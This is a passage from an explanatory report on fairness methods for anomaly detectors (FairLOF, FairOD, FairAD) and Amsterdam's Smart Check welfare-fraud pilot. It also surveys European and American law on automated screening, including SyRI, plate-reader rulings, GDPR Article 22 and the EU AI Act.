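An agency that knows who belongs to which group can compare flag rates as soon as the software has run. The other two goals depend on Y, which an anomaly detector without labels doesn't have. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) notes that most fairness criteria assume such labels and that researchers have barely explored how to audit without them. The agency can eventually measure precision by investigating the people it flagged, but by then it has already investigated those it flagged wrongly. Where wrongdoing is rare, the same investigations also give a good estimate of the false positive rate, since nearly everyone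 in a group is innocent.

A detector can also easily flag groups at equal rates while working badly for one of them. Shekhar and colleagues warn of "laziness", where a detector could pick out real wrongdoers in one group and flag people at random in the other, at the same rate.

### Comparing people with their own group

The simplest correction to the late-filing detector is to score each person against their own group g:

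score(x) = |x − μg| / σg

A threshold of 2.43 then flags 1.5 per cent of each group, so the number of majority members flagged rises from about 90 to 142 and the number of minority members falls from about 60 to 8. An innocent minority member's risk of being flagged falls from 12 to 1.5 per cent, while about 50 more people in the majority come under investigation. Precision stays at 1 per cent, because filing late still has nothing to do with fraud.

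The correction can also flag a minority member for filing at a time that is unremarkable in the majority. The majority's average is 0 and the minority's is 1.5, so a minority member with a value of −1 is 2.5 standard deviations from their own group's average, far enough for the detector to flag them.

More is lost if the groups really offend at different rates. Suppose 5 per cent of the minority and 1 per cent of the majority commit fraud, and a far better detector ranks every fraudster above all the innocent people in their own group. The 142 majority flags would catch all 95 fraudsters in that group and 47 innocent people. The 8 minority flags would catch only 8 of 25 fraudsters. Moving 17 flags from the majority to the minority would catch every fraudster and spare 17 innocent people.

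Deepak P and Abraham accept own-group lists as a solution for a single trait with a few values, but not for combinations of traits. 200 nationalities and 10 ethnicities make 2,000 combinations, so if an agency can investigate only a few hundred people, its list will include no one from most of them.

### Correcting the neighbourhood

Their own method, FairLOF, adjusts the distances behind the local outlier factor. The calculation starts from the distance to a person's k-th nearest neighbour. FairLOF shortens this distance for people whose neighbours come from other groups:

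corrected distance = distance × (1 − λ × W × D × V)

V is the share of the person's neighbours who belong to other groups, and D is the share of the data set that belongs to the person's own group. W is larger when the ordinary detector flags too few members of the largest group. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. FairLOF also shortens the distances between people from different groups, then calculates the outlier score as usual. If the ordinary detector flags too many members of the largest group, the correction lengthens distances instead.

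Suppose four of the five nearest neighbours of the woman in the 75 per cent male police force are men, W is 1.15 and λ is 0.5. Her distance shrinks by 0.5 × 1.15 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 11.5 per cent, so the data around her looks denser and her score falls. For someone whose group makes up 1 per cent of the data and whose neighbours all belong to other groups, the distance shrinks by only 0.6 per cent. Deepak P and Abraham included D to avoid overcorrecting for very small groups, but it leaves the smallest groups with almost no help.

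The researchers tested FairLOF on census records, credit card customers, a survey of academics' use of Wikipedia and students' school records. None of these datasets identified the true outliers, so they measured quality by how far FairLOF agreed with the ordinary detector. When the two detectors' lists of flagged people overlapped by about 90 per cent, the gap between each group's share of the flags and its share of the population shrank by an average of 30 per cent on one measure and 12 per cent on another. Small changes to the list can therefore make it more proportionate, but the tests do not show whether the new list contains more or fewer wrongdoers.

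### Building fairness into training

FairOD, the detector from Shekhar and colleagues, needs each person's group only during training. It is an autoencoder, and its training minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × |correlation between score and group| + γ × ranking loss

The first term is the same as in any autoencoder. The correlation term penalises the network if one group gets higher scores on average. As Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't guarantee equal flag rates, because two groups with equal average scores can still have different shares above the threshold. The term did work well in their tests.

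The ranking loss is meant to keep FairOD from equalizing flag rates without regard to who in each group is most anomalous. An ordinary autoencoder first ranks the members of each group, and the loss penalizes departures from that order, mainly near the top, where members are flagged. When Shekhar and colleagues removed the loss, flag rates stayed nearly equal on most data sets, but the rankings got worse.

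This assumes that the ordinary detector ranks people correctly within each group. In the late-filing example, the detector ranks minority members by their distance from an average that mostly describes the majority. A detector that equalised the flag rates but kept this order would flag about 8 minority members, but they would be the ones least like the majority.

Shekhar and colleagues report that FairOD detected outliers about as well as the ordinary autoencoder, and sometimes better, because it stopped wrongly flagging the smaller group. When Wu and colleagues later tested FairOD on four other data sets, its AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. Some of those data sets were hard for every detector, but on one set of handwritten digits two ordinary detectors scored 0.79 and 0.84. Researchers may tune a method they propose more carefully than the ones they compare it with, which could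 explain part of the difference.

Zhang and Davidson (2020), in *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, set two networks against each other. Their starting point is a detector that maps normal records close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. The training then goes as follows:

1. The detector learns to place normal records near the centre.
2. With the detector frozen, a second network learns to guess each person's protected trait from where the detector placed them.
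3. With the second network frozen, the detector adjusts its placements to keep normal records near the centre while making the guesses worse.
4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate until neither network improves much.

If the second network can no longer guess the trait, the placements carry little information about it, so the scores should be similar across groups. In the COMPAS records of criminal defendants in Florida, the ordinary detector flagged 534 people, 198 from one racial group and 336 from another. The fair version flagged the same number, 263 from the first group and 271 from the second. On all four data sets, the fair version's lower flag rate was at least 80 per cent of its higher one. Accuracy fell slightly on three data sets and rose slightly on the fourth, and training took 6 to 18 times as long.

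Zhang and Davidson also tried training ordinary detectors on equal numbers from each group. This usually helped a little, but on one dataset of digits it made the flag rates more unequal. Collecting more records from a small group is therefore not a reliable fix.

### When one group is much smaller

Zhang and Davidson's method, FairSVDD, did very badly on the smaller group of digits in Wu and colleagues' comparison. Wu and colleagues designed their own detector for groups of unequal size, FairAD, which is an autoencoder with two changes.

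One change is to weight the groups' reconstruction errors:

reconstruction loss = (1 − ε) × larger group's error + ε × smaller group's error

The software sets ε by comparing how much training has reduced each group's error. If the larger group's error has fallen much more, ε rises and training concentrates on the smaller group. The other change affects the short codes the network compresses records into. An extra term rewards codes that are similar across the two groups but varied within each, to keep the smaller group's codes from clustering separately.

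FairAD aims for a fourth goal, catching the same share of true anomalies in each group. On the digits, it caught 71 per cent of them in the larger group and 76 per cent in the smaller. Its 1,200 flags were correct 78 per cent of the time in the larger group and 63 per cent in the smaller, compared with 73 and 27 per cent for MCM, which has no fairness correction. FairAD still flagged about 10 per cent of the larger group and 21 per cent of the smaller, partly because the smaller group contained a higher share of anomalies.

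It did much worse on data about people. On the Florida records, it found 34 per cent of the people who had reoffended, where random selection would have found about 15 per cent. On celebrity photographs, it found 12 per cent of the anomalies, compared with about 10 per cent for random selection.

Researchers have tested all four methods only on standard research data sets or simulated data, never on an agency's live screening. The labels in these data sets are often poor stand-ins for wrongdoing. In the census data that Shekhar and colleagues used, the outliers are people who earn more than $50,000 a year. In Zhang and Davidson's celebrity data, the anomalies are people whom annotators considered plain.

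### What newer work adds

In 2022 Yuan and Wu described fair anomaly detection as "still in its infancy". In 2025 Davidson and Ravi found a serious weakness in the earlier methods: making a detector fair on single traits can worsen how it treats combinations of traits. Two works from 2026 are mainly about how to audit a system.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, criticises the practice of comparing a single number with an arbitrary cut-off. A common cut-off is the American four-fifths rule, which requires the lower of two groups' rates to be at least 80 per cent of the higher. The thesis proposes statistical tests that take uncertainty into account. If the agency in the late-filing example applied the corrected thresholds to a new year's claims, it would expect between 7 and 8 minority flags. Chance could easily produce 4 or 11, so a perfectly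 fair detector would fail the four-fifths rule about half the time.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presents a method for auditing many subgroups. An auditor who tests 200 fairly treated subgroups, with a 5 per cent chance of error in each test, will wrongly report bias against about 10 of them. The method limits the expected share of such errors among the subgroups it reports. This makes it practical to search for unfairness to subgroups such as older migrant women, but the stricter tests make it harder to prove unfairness to small groups.

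### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than most agencies in trying to build a fair system and test it on real applicants. In 2019 the city began work on Smart Check, a risk model to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications need investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

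The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and obvious proxies such as postcodes. The city chose a type of model that let staff inspect its reasoning, and it commissioned assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project.

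Objections from the Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 the Participation Council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

The city chose a fairness goal close to equal false positive rates. It wanted the number of people wrongly flagged, divided by everyone in the group, to be the same across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

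| | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing to justify an investigation, they were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged. The figures imply that caseworkers had judged about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch cases, which is why the two measures differ. Even if the city had equalised its own measure, innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have faced a higher risk than innocent Dutch ones. The city also admitted that the caseworkers' judgements were open to subjective interpretation.

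Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on a year of past applications and had staff check the flags, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

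The city then reweighted the training data. Errors by people with a non-Western nationality counted for less and errors by Westerners for more. Among people without errors, non-Western applicants counted for more and Westerners for less. This weakened any link the model could learn between the habits of non-Western applicants and errors. The reweighting nearly removed the gap by nationality on the city's measure. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked.

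Lighthouse Reports says that reducing one kind of bias is mathematically guaranteed to increase another. The formula at the start of this section shows only that, when base rates differ, a model cannot meet all three goals exactly. A poor model could still improve on several of them at once.

### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city used the model to score nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing whom to flag. It now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others.

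The extra flags probably arose because the threshold was far too low. More than half of the training cases carried the label "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally sent on only about 7 per cent of applications. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose the applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. If the rates were 18 and 22 per cent, a gap at least as large as the one between them would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

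In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still includes the claim that it chooses cases better than staff do.

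### What went wrong in Amsterdam?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In his view, the city gave up on a technical problem it might have solved. The low threshold supports this view, since it was a simple mistake that was easy to fix.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thought the idea was wrong from the start. He had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off in ways that would be hard to detect. The result for parents shows that such side effects do occur. He also doubts that a city may use records of past behaviour to judge what people will do in future.

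Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that the city went back to caseworkers it had found to be biased in its own tests. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group has always said so. She would rather the city had dealt with the cost of living and the paperwork that claimants face.

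The city had a good reason to stop even without the evidence of bias, because a system meant to reduce investigations had increased them. The pilot shows that equal results on past applications may not last when an agency uses the model on new applicants, so the agency has to keep measuring results after launch. One short pilot can't show that a fair model is impossible.

### Who may hold the list?

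All these corrections require knowing who belongs to which group. FairOD and the method from Zhang and Davidson need this information for every training record, and own-group scoring needs it for everyone the system scores. Many people would rather not reveal their religion, ethnicity or disability to an agency that investigates them.

Testing a detector for fairness takes less data than training it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 3 per cent in one group and 1.5 per cent in another, an auditor needs to know the traits of about 1,500 people from each group. A separate body could collect this data from volunteers and report only totals, though volunteers may not be representative. The minority in the late-filing example has only 500 members, so an audit there would need several years of data.

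Amsterdam divided the work in a similar way. Data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists individual applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### A fair share of a bad search

Amnesty International's *AINL 2023 briefing algoritmebeleid* (2023) says it is practically impossible to develop such systems without bias or discrimination. Even a perfectly fair system could still flag people for no good reason. After the own-group correction, the late-filing agency still does no better than choosing at random, and equal flag rates don't justify reading anyone's file because of the hour they filed. Equal rates can even make a bad search look more respectable, since no group can complain that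 it is flagged more often than the others.

This objection is weaker where an agency has to check people somehow. Amsterdam has to look at some welfare applications before it pays, and until 2007 it visited every applicant at home. If some checks are unavoidable, it matters who gets checked. De Zwart suggests using the software instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied, in which case a false positive would lead only to an unnecessary letter.

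## What does the law allow?

Amsterdam chose to stop Smart Check after the city's data protection bodies had approved it. Very few laws regulate anomaly detection specifically. What an agency or a bank may do with a detector depends mostly on older rules on privacy, personal data and discrimination, and in the European Union also on the AI Act of 2024.

### May an agency pool everyone's records?

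In 2014 the Dutch parliament passed a law that let public bodies link their files to look for benefit and tax fraud. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, there was no meaningful debate, and the law followed nearly ten years of pilot projects that had no specific legal basis. The system, SyRI, could combine 17 categories of data, including fines, property, debts and health insurance. It compared the linked records with secret indicators and reported the people who matched. The government said the software didn't learn by itself, which would make SyRI more like a set of written rules than an anomaly detector, but it disclosed too little for a court to check this.

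Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with it only under a clear law, for a legitimate aim, and as far as is necessary in a democratic society. Judges therefore look for a fair balance between what the public gains and what individuals lose. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court accepted the aim of catching fraud but found no fair balance. Residents had no way to learn why the software had picked them out, and no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed so much data. Nazir notes in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* that the court also saw a risk of discrimination, because the government used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

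The government had argued that fraudsters would adapt if they knew the indicators. The court refused to approve a system it couldn't examine, though it didn't order the government to publish the indicators. The government didn't appeal. The judgment doesn't forbid linking files, so a narrower law with independent checks might survive.

Three years later, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2023) considered police laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed software to analyse stored police data. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir. It didn't use AI, but the law's wording allowed it. The judges therefore set their standards on the assumption that police would use AI, as bidt, a Bavarian research institute, explains in *Artificial intelligence in court*.

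The court treated analysis as an intrusion in its own right, even if police had collected every record lawfully, because combining records can reveal things that no single record shows. How serious the intrusion is depends on which data and methods police may use. If detectives looking for a gang that blows up cash machines search for cars seen near several of the explosions, they start from known facts. The judges considered it more intrusive to let software search the data for statistical irregularities and draw conclusions from what it finds, as an anomaly detector does. Police may carry out a serious intrusion only if there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. Parliament itself must set the basic limits on data and methods, and if it leaves the details to the police, they must publish their criteria.

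The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to change its own, according to International IDEA's *Police use of surveillance software ruled unconstitutional* (2023). Federal and state lawmakers have since passed various new rules, and Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, reports that two of them already face constitutional complaints. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, don't understand why lawmakers make so little use of the simplest limit the court offered, leaving some data out. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that permanently merging the files of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders is a serious intrusion even before any analysis runs, and that laws with no storage limits are unconstitutional for that reason alone.

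### When does tracking a car become a search?

American law has no general counterpart to these balancing tests. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so courts ask whether police have intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If they have, they generally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause. For decades, drivers on public roads had almost no reasonable expectation of privacy.

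The Supreme Court complicated this in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned months of phone mast records. The majority reasoned that people carry their phones everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices, and that the records let police trace anyone's past movements. In June 2026, the Court extended the ruling to a few hours of Google location data in *Chatrie v. United States*. The majority rejected the government's argument that such a short period didn't count, saying the Fourth Amendment protects people regardless of how much information police obtain.

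Lower courts now disagree about whether this reasoning covers automatic plate readers.

| Ruling | Records | A search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, Supreme Court, 2018 | Phone masts, about 101 points a day | Yes |
| Norfolk, Virginia, federal trial court, January 2026 | Plate readers across the city | No |
| *Porter*, federal appeals court, March 2026 | Plate reader | No |
| *Chatrie*, Supreme Court, June 2026 | Google, about 720 points a day | Yes |
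| *Kyle*, federal trial court in Oklahoma, October 2026 | More than 50 plate sightings in a month | Yes |
| Federal trial court in Alabama, November 2026 | Plate-reader query | No |

In the Oklahoma case, a deputy looked up Melisa Kyle's car mainly because it had a California plate. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence decision*, reports that the deputy had seen the car change lanes without signalling, but Reason's *Despite a Notable Victory in Oklahoma* (2026) says he hadn't yet witnessed any violation. He later found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence and called the search "indiscriminate mass surveillance".

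In Alabama, Judge Bill Lewis found her reasoning unpersuasive. He wrote that a plate reader gives only a snapshot of a car, and that courts must judge the network as it is rather than speculate about its future (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

Lewis is right that plate-reader records are much sparser. Kyle's car produced fewer than two sightings a day, and a plate reader can't track anyone indoors. But *Chatrie* makes it harder to rely on the small number of sightings, and even a few can reveal a lot if they include a clinic or a church. The better argument for the police is that anyone on the road could have seen the car, although nobody could have watched every road for a month.

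For now, most judges still side with the police, and Hill's ruling doesn't bind other judges. The Fifth Circuit appeals court (2026) decided *Porter* before *Chatrie*, but a Seventh Circuit panel also seemed unconvinced by a challenge from two Illinois residents, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Skeptical Of Reviving License Plate Surveillance Suit*. The Norfolk case is on appeal to the Fourth Circuit, which will have to take *Chatrie* into account, as WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) notes.

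The courts in these plate-reader cases didn't have to decide whether software may scan every driver's history for odd routes, as the Border Patrol's does. *Carpenter*'s concern about tracking people who aren't under investigation applies more strongly to such a scan than to a query about one car. The law treats searches of bank data differently. Courts have long held that customers share bank records voluntarily with their bank, and *Chatrie* repeats the Court's view that phone location differs in kind from those records.

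Even a win on this question mainly helps criminal defendants. Judges can exclude the drugs found in Kyle's car, but an innocent driver has no evidence to exclude and has to sue, as Alek Schott did in Texas.

### May a flag decide by itself?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police. Agencies usually argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a human makes the decision.

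In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it outlined the method but kept the weights secret and pointed out that the lender had made the decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender could say it didn't know how the score was calculated, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the woman would have no one to question. In her case, the court noted, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

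Under this test, a human signature isn't enough, and judges have to look at how much the score influences the outcome. If European law had applied to Michigan's MiDAS, it would plainly have failed. British staff don't see the score for Universal Credit advances, so they can hardly base refusals on it. The Swedish model is a harder case. A high score automatically started an investigation, so a court would have to decide whether being investigated affects a parent significantly enough. The Hague judges thought a SyRI report did significantly affect private life, but left open whether it met the GDPR's exact definition.

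In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of an Austrian after a phone company refused them a €10-a-month contract. People subject to such automated decisions can demand an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the details to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

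In 2022, the same court set a stricter limit on screening air passengers. EU law lets governments compare passenger records with criteria set in advance to look for terrorists and serious criminals. The judges held that the requirement to set criteria in advance rules out self-learning software that can change them without human involvement, partly because a passenger might never learn why the software had produced a match. The ruling would probably exclude an anomaly detector that updates its own baseline. However, it interprets only one directive and doesn't ban such detectors elsewhere.

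Britain inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most automated decisions if people are told about them and can have a human review them, but it sets tighter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

### Is unequal flagging discrimination?

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A detector that adds points for ethnicity does this, and European law accepts almost no justification for it. In 2023 an appeals court in The Hague barred the Dutch border police from using ethnicity to select travellers for checks, even as one factor among several. The law is less clear-cut on citizenship, since the EU's race equality directive doesn't cover different treatment based on nationality, but British law counts nationality as part of race.

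Most of the disparities described so far would instead raise a question of indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The Dutch student finance agency, for example, paid larger grants to students who lived away from their parents. It used a written risk profile to choose which students to check, based on their age, type of course and distance from their parents' address. Ethnicity wasn't in the profile, but students with a migration background were checked far more often. The government admitted indirect discrimination in 2024 and promised €61 million to more than 10,000 students.

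The late-filing detector would fail an early step of the justification test. Stopping fraud is a legitimate aim, but the detector finds fraud no better than chance, so it isn't an appropriate means. The British advances model would pass that step, since its referrals find fraud more often than random checks do. It is weakest on necessity, because the department would have to explain why it couldn't refer fewer people aged 55 to 65, about whom the model was more often wrong, without missing much more fraud.

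The same law can also make it harder to correct bias. If an agency compares each claimant with their own ethnic group, two people who file at the same hour can get different results because of their ethnicity. That looks like direct discrimination, even though the purpose of the comparison is to treat the groups equally. A method such as FairOD, which uses the trait only in training, is easier to defend, but courts have given little guidance on it.

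Claimants also have to prove their case, but in EU law they can shift the burden of proof to the other side by presenting facts that suggest discrimination. In 1989 the Court of Justice made this easier for women at the Danish company Danfoss, where men earned 6.85 per cent more on average and nobody could tell how the company set individual wages. Because the pay system was so opaque, the company had to show that it was fair.

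A welfare claimant faces the same opacity but has no average to rely on, because she knows that the agency investigated her but not how often it investigates other people. If the agency holds no data on ethnicity, as Denmark's agency says is the case for the people it scores, it can't give her investigation rates by ethnicity either. Successful cases therefore tend to depend on journalists, auditors or leaked files.

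British public bodies must consider how their policies affect equality, even if no claimant has produced statistics. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using a face recognition system without properly checking whether the system made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. The system identified people rather than looking for anomalies, but the same duty would apply to a public body's fraud detector.

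In the United States, a constitutional claim of racial discrimination requires proof of intent. The higher audit rate for Black taxpayers came from software that had no information on race, so it would be very hard to challenge that way. Some statutes also prohibit unintended disparities, but in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against such disparities in programmes it funds.

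### What does the AI Act ban, and what escapes?

The AI Act sorts systems by their use. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems and imposes few on most others. Software that only applies rules written by people generally falls outside its definition of AI. Software enforcing Medicare's rule against billing for more than 24 hours in a day would not count as AI, and much of MiDAS probably wouldn't either, despite the harm it did.

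The bans have applied since February 2025. One covers software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, so police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because the ban concerns predictions about people, it generally doesn't cover a program like PredPol, which forecasts where crimes will happen. The act's preamble also excludes customs tools that predict where drugs are likely to be, for example from known trafficking routes. A European force that scored individual drivers only on their travel patterns would risk breaking the ban, but it might avoid this by presenting the same software as a way to find drugs.

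| System | Banned? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare risk model | Only if it amounts to social scoring | Probably |
| Bank's payment-fraud detector | No | No |
| Camera that detects behaviour without identifying people | Usually not | Disputable |

For the welfare model, the relevant ban is on social scoring, which means treating people badly because of their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the data come from an unrelated context or the treatment is disproportionate. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud from information such as a spouse's nationality or social media behaviour. A model that uses rent and income would normally fall outside the ban. It would probably still be high-risk, because that category includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. An agency could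 argue that choosing whom to check isn't evaluating eligibility, but it couldn't rely on the act's exception for minor preparatory tasks, which doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

The act doesn't class the bank's detector as high-risk. It lists credit scoring as high-risk but expressly exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Money laundering isn't quite the same as fraud, but banks' checks for it aren't on the list either. The preamble also keeps financial intelligence units' administrative analysis out of the law enforcement category. These exclusions leave a large gap, given what the Dutch auditors found about customers with foreign-sounding names. Separate EU rules on money laundering will fill part of it from July 2027. They require meaningful human involvement when a bank uses automated processing to refuse or drop a customer, who may ask for an explanation and challenge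 the decision. The rules make an exception for reports of suspicious transactions.

The camera is the hardest to classify. It doesn't identify anyone, so the rules on remote biometric identification don't apply. Detecting a punch isn't emotion recognition either, though reporting an "aggressive mood" might be. That leaves the high-risk category for profiling people in the course of detecting crime. The legal definition of profiling includes analysing a person's behaviour or movements, which seems to describe the camera fairly well. A police force could argue that the software evaluates a scene rather than a person, and that someone lying down is not a suspect. Until a court or the Commission settles this, the main limits on such cameras come from data protection and national law, such as the French trial's list of eight events.

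Police data analysis is an easier case. Pfeffer (2026) argues in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that the tools German police use for it will regularly count as high-risk.

High-risk status would bring real protection. Developers must test for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and people can ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. But these duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems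 into line.

The delay happened because companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also extended the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias. This is useful for auditors, and the developer of a bank's detector may find it easier to test for ethnic disparities even though the system isn't high-risk.

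### What have courts and regulators stopped?

Judges ended SyRI and Australia's robodebt, and they forced Hesse to rewrite its police law. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using nationality data in the childcare benefits affair. Sweden's welfare agency withdrew its model during an inspection, but the regulator closed the case without a ruling. In the United States, voters and councils have probably had more effect on plate readers than judges have. More than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew contracts, according to *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026). Tokson is more optimistic about the courts than their record so far seems to justify.

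Officials who think present safeguards suffice have some legal support. The Hague court agreed that governments need to detect fraud. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, read the German ruling as confirmation that police may, in principle, analyse data automatically, and he promised to write its restrictions into state law (*Herrmann*, Euro Security, 2023). In Britain, a watchdog with access to classified evidence found that the safeguards on the advances model were effective. Flock says that Hill's ruling contradicts the great weight of authority, which is true of the decisions so far.

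Their case is weakest on timing. The SyRI law was in force for about five years before the court rejected it. The Swedish model ran for about twelve years, and the Dutch student finance agency used its profile for more than ten. In each case, secrecy or missing data made it hard for the people affected to discover a problem, let alone prove one. German lawmakers could address this in the bills that would give federal police automated data analysis. But in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) finds that the drafts leave open how they would prevent discrimination and how a person wrongly singled out could get effective redress.
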